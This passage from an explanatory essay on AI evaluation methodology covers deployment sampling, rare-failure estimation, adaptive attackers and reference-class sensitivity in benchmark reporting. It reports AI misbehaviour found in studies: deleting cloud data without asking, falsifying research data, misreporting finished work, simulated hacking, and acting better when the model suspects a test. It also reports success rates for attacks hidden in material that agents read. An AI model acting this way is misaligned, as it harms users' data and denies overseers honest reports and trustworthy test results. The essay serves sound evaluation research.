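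The sampling also gives more weight to long conversations. It picks user messages at random, so a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one. This weighting is right for estimating the share of replies that are bad, but not the share of conversations that contain a bad reply.

OpenAI has since simulated its employees' use of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks. An AI monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models got the same tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain the gap. OpenAI presents this mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because outside users have different tasks.

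### Public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't normally use private ChatGPT logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a paper by two OpenAI researchers, tests whether a public dataset called WildChat could replace those logs. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in private traffic.

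For 95% of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. The rates covered four orders of magnitude, so WildChat could still help distinguish common faults from rare ones. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use it to decide which faults to investigate but shouldn't rely on it to choose between similar models.

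WildChat worked worst for faults in long tasks and tool use, such as lying about what a tool returned. The raw errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Rankings of models may depend less on the population of prompts than rates do. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often an OpenAI model found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with one from published results of Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes situations to test models. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults may be informative about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, but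 they don't know which is right. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about disasters.

### What ordinary use can't show

Sampling ordinary conversations is a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but we should expect it about ten times in 100 million conversations. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

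If n independent cases produce no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. A million conversations without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of one in 330,000, or about 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, gives a much weaker limit of 0.57% if a model refuses them all. Even this limit assumes the requests are independent. If they came in groups of ten similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 274 independent requests.

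The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that unless we assume some connection between test prompts and real ones, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use. The model might fail on exactly the conversations that the testers left out.

Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This supports OpenAI's warning that failure rates on such prompts don't represent those in ordinary use.

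The tests' designers wanted prompts like those of attackers, who make up a tiny part of ordinary traffic, so a mismatch with that traffic doesn't show that the tests are bad. Kaur makes no claim about how close the tests are to real attacks and knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with. Differences in wording also don't show how much the failure rates differ, because two requests can look very different and still exploit the same weakness.

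### The attacker as the unit

Average rates are a poor guide to the risk from determined attackers, because attackers can choose their prompts and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from the model's answers, so their later attempts are often better.

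Evaluators should therefore report the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The company Gray Swan tested AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material they would read. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has carried out one trial, not a hundred.

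A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if the same attack would probably have worked on an unsafe model and not on a safe one. A "safe" model here is one with an acceptable level of risk, which may still sometimes give harmful answers. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so its failure divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If it also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. To weigh a failed attack, we need to know how well it works on both kinds of model, but developers rarely report this.

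### Estimating rare behaviour

Researchers have developed ways to estimate rare rates without waiting for enough failures to appear by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) distinguishes variation between prompts from variation between a model's answers to the same prompt, and deals with the second. It uses importance sampling, which starts with an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The estimate is then

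probability of harm = average over the altered model's answers of h × (p ÷ q),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the chances of that answer from the original and altered models. An answer that the altered model gives 10,000 times as often counts for only a 10,000th as much.

This works well only if the altered model produces all the main kinds of harmful answer. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested many ways of building such models on 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, such as swearing. The probability of the behaviour ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The paper checked the results against a billion answers from a small language model. No method both used little compute and accurately reproduced the way the original model misbehaved. Prompting the model to misbehave took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples.

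Researchers also need to specify a distribution of prompts to say how often a behaviour occurs across them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this explicitly in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They turn random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen from a helper model's vocabulary, then estimate how often a prompt makes the tested model produce a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

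The researchers reached the rare cases in stages. For one Nvidia model, the longest tenth of the answers to 1,000 random prompts had at least 637 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those answers to get a new set, in which the longest tenth of the answers had at least 1,267 tokens. After another round, about 93% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%.

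That probability was for prompts built with a small Qwen model as the helper. It rose to 54.5% for the same model and the same fault when the researchers used the Nvidia model's own vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, and that none of their figures estimate rates in actual use. The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same distribution. With the Qwen helper, the estimates for ten models ranged from 0.4% to 100%.

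*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, which extrapolates from small tests to large-scale use. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then uses the statistics of extreme values to forecast the worst cases among many more prompts. The method can be used even when the test produces no failures, but it requires the test prompts to come from the same population as the later ones.

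Deployment simulation could also cover rarer failures if it sampled risky conversations more heavily and then corrected for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest. In the invented example, testers could estimate the 2% rate from a few thousand high-pressure conversations and multiply it by the 0.1% of traffic that such conversations make up. They would still need to sample ordinary conversations to find the other thousand faults.

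### When a model recognises a test

Even with the right mix of prompts, a test can give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently in conversations it classifies as tests. Suppose a model misreports its work in 2% of the high-pressure conversations it classifies as real, but in only 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the testers will measure 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 1.9%, five times as high, and running more tests of the same kind won't close the gap.

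Tests are often easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, mainly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, which is a strong argument for using real conversations as test material.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of samples included written reasoning from Astra that it might be in a test, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned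 the model was.

Recognising a test can also make the measured rate too high. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises its actions have no consequences. UK AISI considered this possibility for Astra's simulated hacking, since Astra often wondered whether its surroundings were real. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they aren't, the 12% rate overstates the danger. But UK AISI also noted past incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before going out of bounds. So it would be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model said it was in a test.

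Real tasks don't remove the problem completely. In the simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test recognition in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the difference. Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor when OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs. This is reassuring, but models can recognise a test without writing that they have, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. Leaving out those tasks also changes the population, and the remaining tasks may be easier or less suspicious.

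The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by a task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A test containing an odd request can still represent actual use if the same request from a real user would also make the model think it was in a test. Fake file names or a broken website are a bigger problem, because real users' systems won't contain them.

### Matching the population to the decision

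These populations suit different decisions, and so do the units.

| Decision | Suitable prompts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| How many faults to prepare for after release | Recent traffic from the same product | Message or day |
| Whether a business should use the model | That business's own conversations | Conversation or customer |
| Which of two versions misbehaves less | The same prompts for both, from the intended use | Message or task |
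| Whether safeguards will stop attackers | Attacks that adapt to the model's answers | Campaign with a stated number of attempts |
| Whether a dangerous failure is possible at all | Any realistic prompts that testers can find | One reproducible failure |

Testers don't need a representative sample for the last decision. If they can reliably get a model to explain how to make a dangerous weapon, the developer should act even if no ordinary user would send the prompts they used. But the testers shouldn't use the share of their prompts that worked to predict how often the model would do this for ordinary users.

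For the second, a business can often combine the developer's rate for each kind of conversation with its own records. Suppose a charity that gives debt advice wants to use the model that sometimes claims to have finished its work. If 30% of the charity's conversations are high-pressure, it should expect the fault in about 0.6% of all its conversations, 200 times the rate in general traffic.

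## How to report sensitivity to the reference class

The debt-advice charity could estimate its own fault rate only because it had separate rates for high-pressure and ordinary conversations. Most published results about AI systems give a single figure for one population, and readers with a different population can't adjust it. Evaluators can help by reporting reference class sensitivity, which is how much a result changes when they vary the reference class within defensible limits. This takes little extra work for a benchmark score, because the evaluator already has the test results and only needs to change the weights. It takes more work for a comparison with humans, which may require testing more people.

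### Six steps

An evaluator could proceed like this:

1. State the decision that the result should inform, and the target population for that decision.
2. Name the reference class behind the result, and explain why it is a fair substitute for the target population.
3. List the other reference classes that someone could defend for the same decision, if possible before seeing any results.
4. Recompute the result for each of them.
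5. Report the lowest and highest results. Say whether any alternative changes the sign of an effect, the order of two systems, or whether a system meets a required standard.
6. Publish the result for each subgroup, with the number of cases, so that readers can apply their own weights.

The hardest part is deciding which alternative reference classes are defensible. Stating the decision first rules out many of them. In the bank example, income counted for the applicant compared with everyone who applied (+5) and against the applicant compared with approved applicants (−10). If the bank wants to explain a rejection, everyone who applied is the wrong comparison, so the bank doesn't need to report that the sign changes. But it could defend using either all approved applicants or only those similar to the applicant. Income and missed payments count against the applicant in both of these comparisons,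 but which one counts more changes. The bank can therefore give both as reasons for the rejection, but it shouldn't say which was more important.

Evaluators should list alternative reference classes before they know the results, because people who know the results can leave out inconvenient classes, perhaps without meaning to. For example, experts in US detention cases tended to favour the norms that suited the side they usually worked for. It's often too late to do this because the results of a popular benchmark are already public. The evaluator can then admit to having known the results and invite people who would prefer a different result to propose alternatives.

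### The ranges for models A and B

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy model A, which solves 90% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, or model B, which solves 70% and 50%. In the company's records, short tasks have made up between 40% and 80% of each month's tasks.

| Share of short tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 58% | −10 points |
| 60% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
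| 80% | 76% | 66% | +10 points |

A scores 48–76% and B scores 58–66%. The models tie when 60% of tasks are short, which is inside the company's range, so the ranking is undetermined. More test tasks of the same two kinds wouldn't settle it, because the company is unsure what share of its own work is short tasks.

One model can beat another on every mix even when their ranges overlap, so the overlap between the two ranges isn't what makes the ranking undetermined. The third model, which solves 95% of short tasks and 55% of long ones, scores 71–87% over the same range of mixes. This overlaps with A's 48–76%, yet the third model beats A on every mix, by 11 to 23 points. Evaluators should therefore report the range of one model's lead over the other on the same mix, as well as each model's own range.

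### Why the extremes lie at the ends

Each extra percentage point of short tasks adds 0.7 points to A's score, whatever the share was before, so the score's lowest and highest values are at the ends of the allowed range. B's score and the difference between the two scores also have their lowest and highest values there.

With more than two types of task, the highest and lowest scores and leads lie at the corners of the region of allowed mixes. Suppose up to 10% of the company's tasks are projects that take a week, of which A solves none and B solves 10%. The share of short tasks can still be anything from 40% to 80%, and long tasks make up the rest. The evaluator needs to check only four mixes, each combining the lowest or highest share of short tasks with the lowest or highest share of projects. A's lowest score is now 46%, and its lead over B ranges from −10 to +12 points.

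Checking only the ends of the range works for weighted averages but not for every result. For example, the absolute gap between A and B is 10 points at both ends and zero in the middle, so an evaluator who checked only the ends would miss the tie. A time horizon comes from a fitted curve rather than a simple average, so it's safer to try some intermediate mixes too.

When tasks vary continuously in difficulty, there may be too many mixes to check one by one. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a lead can change:

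change in lead ≤ L × W.

Here L is the most the lead can change per unit of difficulty, and W is the average distance the weight has to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. A model whose lead on one mix is greater than L × W also leads on the other.

For A and B, let short tasks be at 0 on the scale and long ones at 1. A leads by 20 points on short tasks and trails by 30 on long ones, so L is 50. Going from 80% short tasks to 40% moves 0.4 of the weight a distance of 1, so W is 0.4. The lead can therefore change by at most L × W, or 20 points, and here it changes by exactly that much. With more levels of difficulty the limit is usually looser, so a model may stay ahead after the mix changes even if its lead was smaller than L × W.

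### Who sets the range

Suppose A's developer says short tasks make up 65% to 80% of tasks at companies like this one. Across that range, A leads by 2.5 to 10 points. B's developer says the share is 40% to 55%, and across that range B leads by 2.5 to 10 points. Each developer could truthfully advertise that its model won on every mix it tried.

A range that is too wide can also mislead. If the share of short tasks can vary from 0% to 100%, A's score ranges from 20% to 90% and B's from 50% to 70%. A developer who expected to lose could use this overlap to argue that no comparison is possible.

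The range therefore needs evidence, as the scores do. The company's monthly records are good evidence for its own decision. A public leaderboard has many users with different needs, so its operators could ask several groups of users to describe their work and choose a range that covers all their answers. If only the two developers are available, the evaluator can let each propose a range and report results for both ranges.

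Some researchers vary the weights at random instead. *BenchScope* (2026) did this for a leaderboard that combined six benchmarks, and found that moderate changes produced a different top model 19% of the time. It concludes that the top spot is "a weighting convention". This warning is useful, but the 19% depends on how the researchers drew the weights, and random weights may not match anybody's needs. The leading model ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics, so someone who wanted a model for mathematics would need a much larger change in the weights.

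### The difference from a confidence interval

A range over reference classes measures a different kind of uncertainty from a confidence interval, though the two look alike. Suppose A's scores of 90% and 20% come from one attempt at each of 80 short tasks and 20 long ones. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for A's score on the two extreme mixes, both with this many tasks and with 100 times as many.

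| Share of short tasks | A's score | Interval with 100 tasks | Interval with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 37–59% | 47–49% |
| 80% | 76% | 70–82% | 75–77% |

More testing narrows each interval but not the 28-point difference between the two rows. That difference would shrink only if the company learned more about its future tasks. If it found that 70% to 80% of them would be short, A would score 69–76% and B 64–66%, and the company could choose A.

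With 100 tasks, the interval is wider for the mix of mostly long tasks, because that score depends heavily on only 20 results. A reader who reweights published results therefore needs to know the number of cases of each type.

A 95% confidence interval also comes with a probability, since 95% of such intervals should contain the true value, but the range from 48% to 76% does not, because nobody has said how likely each mix is. The company could treat every share from 40% to 80% as equally likely and average over them. The two models would then tie at 62%, which hides that either could be 10 points better in a given month.

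Confidence intervals also depend on the choice of population. Even an interval for what NIST calls generalized accuracy depends on which wider population the evaluator has in mind. Xu and colleagues found 13 models in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified when they treated the tasks as independent draws from one population, 12 when they kept each software project's share of the tasks fixed, and only 4 when they gave all the tasks from a project the same random weight. An evaluator therefore has to say how new tasks would arise before counting the models tied for the lead.

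### Sensitivity checks in recent benchmarks

Some benchmark papers already include such checks, and sometimes the rankings change little. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks involving NFTs, which are digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. The top three models kept their places under all three weightings of the tasks, while Claude Haiku 5.5 moved between fourth and sixth. The paper also reports the rankings with each of 41 clusters of related tasks removed in turn. GPT-6.1 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 second in every case but one, where they swapped places. Someone choosing between those two might want to know what was in that cluster, but the check gives no reason to doubt that both belong near the top.

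Scores can change much more than ranks. *AcuityBench* (2026) measures how well models judge how urgently a patient needs care. Leaving out one source of cases changed some scores by up to 13.5 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.7 stayed in first place and Llama 3.3 70B in last. Giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy. A hospital could use these results to make a shortlist, but not to predict how often a model would misjudge its own patients. According to the paper, overall accuracy describes the released mix of cases, not the patients in any real service. Leaving out one source at a time doesn't correct for this, because the remaining mix may be no closer to a hospital's patients.

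In other cases, a sensitivity check shows that the headline result depends on one choice. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods of finding the right skill (a packaged set of instructions) for an agent. One method led when a certain type of query had no weight, and another led when that type had at least half the weight, though every prediction stayed the same. Removing that type from the full test changed the overall leader, while removing any one of eight smaller groups did not. Users therefore need to find out what share of their own queries are of that type.

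### What existing guidance requires

The most direct guidance on target populations comes from medicine. International guidelines for clinical trials require researchers to define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, including which patients it covers. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adapt this for AI with a four-part definition that includes the population or scope of the claim. They accept that any choice of weights for different kinds of question is subjective. They suggest reporting a range of results across different methods of estimating the same quantity, but not across different populations.

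*REFORMS*, a checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning, also begins with the population that a claim is about. Later items cover how researchers selected their data, whether the evaluation data are representative, and how uncertain the results are. The appendix shows why even the first item is needed. In a review of 32 quantitative sociology papers, only 9 gave enough information for a reader to identify the target population with confidence. Of 49 medical studies of strokes, 33 defined a target population. The appendix also describes a reanalysis of data on how far Twitter posts spread, in which equally reasonable research designs led to different results. This is a good reason for researchers to try alternative designs as well as describe the one they chose.

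*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with humans should describe who those people were, how they recruited them, how they got them to perform at their best, and how the human test differed from the AI one. OpenAI's bar exam announcement would have been much clearer with such details. The standard also says developers should report results under alternative testing conditions, and state what evidence would show their conclusions to be wrong and whether they registered this in advance. But developers could meet the standard by describing a single group of people, without considering how a different group would have changed the comparison.

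In January 2026, NIST also released draft general advice on testing language models, NIST AI 800-2. The advice is voluntary and covers defining the objectives, running the tests and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft recommends that evaluators document how they intend to use the results and whether each benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

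Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices in more detail. The draft discusses sensitivity analyses, but mainly for choices such as prompt wording. It notes that scores vary with the model's random choices and the selection of test items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. Readers could then reweight a score if they can tell what type of task each item is.

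Civil rights groups asked for more in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 organisations signed. It recommends separate results for legally protected groups, such as those defined by race or disability, when AI systems are used in areas like housing and lending. NFHA, a US fair housing organisation, had tried the draft guidance on models that recommend homes to buyers, and concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure. A test that reports results only by type of task could show that a model recommends homes well overall, but miss that it steers buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods.

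The attribution checklist by Sarpong and Commey is the most explicit about reference classes. Its ten items include the background data, the method of filling in absent features, and the uncertainty from sampling. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution's dependence on its background is a fault only if the researcher fails to state the background or presents the result as the only correct one. This is right but incomplete. Their own example, a model of credit risk, uses 1,000 cases from the training data as the background and doesn't show whether income's attribution would have the same sign if the background were approved borrowers. Two banks with the same model could follow all ten items and, using different backgrounds, report +5 and −10 for income.

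| Guidance | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimands framework | The target population and the exact quantity | A range over different populations |
| *REFORMS* | The target population, and whether the data represent it | Results for other defensible populations |
| STREAM | The human comparison group, other test conditions and advance registration | The effect of choosing different people |
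| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Intended use, sensitivity to test settings and item-level results | Alternative task populations |
| Attribution checklist | The background data and how the software uses them | Other backgrounds suited to the same question |

Together, these documents cover the first two steps of the procedure well and the last one partly. None requires evaluators to list other defensible reference classes in advance, recompute the result for each, and report whether the conclusion changes. The best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, covers even less of the procedure because it excludes the interpretation of results.

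### Too many numbers to act on

A table of results for different populations doesn't show a decision-maker which one to use, so it can't solve what Hájek called the epistemological problem of the reference class. But it can turn that problem into a question about the decision-maker's own situation. In the comparison of A and B, A is the better choice if more than 60% of the decision-maker's tasks are short, and B is the better choice otherwise. Most companies could estimate that share by looking at a sample of their recent work.

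If a company can't tell, it may still be able to choose. B's worst score over the range is 58% and A's is 48%, so a cautious company would pick B. A company that wants to limit how much it could lose by choosing the wrong model has no reason to prefer either, since the most it could lose is 10 points in both cases. A company could also use both models, as suggested earlier, which would solve 66–82% of the tasks over the range.

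People who want a single headline figure could use a standard mix, such as the even spread over difficulty levels that Sun and colleagues offer as a default. They consider a case where we know how much better one model is on average across the whole scale, but not where its advantage lies. They argue that an even spread is then the only weighting that guarantees a measured lead at least as large as that average.

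But an even spread depends on how the evaluator divides up the tasks. If short and long tasks each get half the weight, B wins 60 to 55. If the evaluator splits the short tasks into "very short" and "fairly short" and weights all three types equally, A wins by about 67 to 63. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each question's difficulty from models' results, though the answer then depends on the scale they use for difficulty. A standard mix is fine for a headline score as long as the other results appear next to it.

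### Wide ranges with clear results

A wide range may also make a clear result look useless. A busy reader might ignore the whole comparison because A's range of 48–76% looks very uncertain. But suppose the company needs a model that solves at least 55% of its tasks. B meets this standard on every mix in the range, while A meets it only when at least half of the tasks are short. The company can safely buy B, even though it doesn't know which model would score higher.

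The same can happen with rates of bad behaviour. The model that falsely claims to have finished its work did so in 2% of high-pressure conversations and about 0.003% of conversations in general use. If the developer would fix any fault that affects more than one conversation in 100,000, it would decide to fix this one at either rate.

An evaluator should first report what holds for every defensible reference class, then give the range. If a conclusion changes within the range, the point where it changes is usually more useful than the extremes. For A and B, the evaluator should therefore report the 60% before the 48% and the 76%.

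Showing results for individual tasks or types of task also helps. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims that a method is the best so far, recommends publishing these alongside average scores. It notes that a model may win few comparisons either because it is weak in general or because different tasks favour different models. Neither an average nor a range of averages can distinguish these cases, but a buyer would respond to them differently.

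### Private deployment data

Many decisions don't require anyone to share usage data, although developers may say they can't describe their target population because those data are private. If an evaluator publishes A's and B's success rates on short and long tasks, a company can weight those rates by the mix of tasks in its own records without disclosing the result. The evaluator can also keep the test questions secret, as long as it describes the types of task well enough for readers to recognise their own.

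The objection is stronger when a developer makes a claim about its own users, such as how often they receive a harmful answer. Even then, the developer could publish the approximate share of each kind of conversation without releasing any conversations. It should combine very small groups, because they might identify someone and rarely have enough cases for a reliable rate.

Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's figures. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose showing them to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for private data. As in an audit that uses Shapley values, the third party should draw its own sample from the full records. It could then confirm, for example, that short tasks made up between 40% and 80% of the total in each of the past 12 months. That statement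 would reveal nothing about any user, and it would be enough for a reader to check the range for models A and B.
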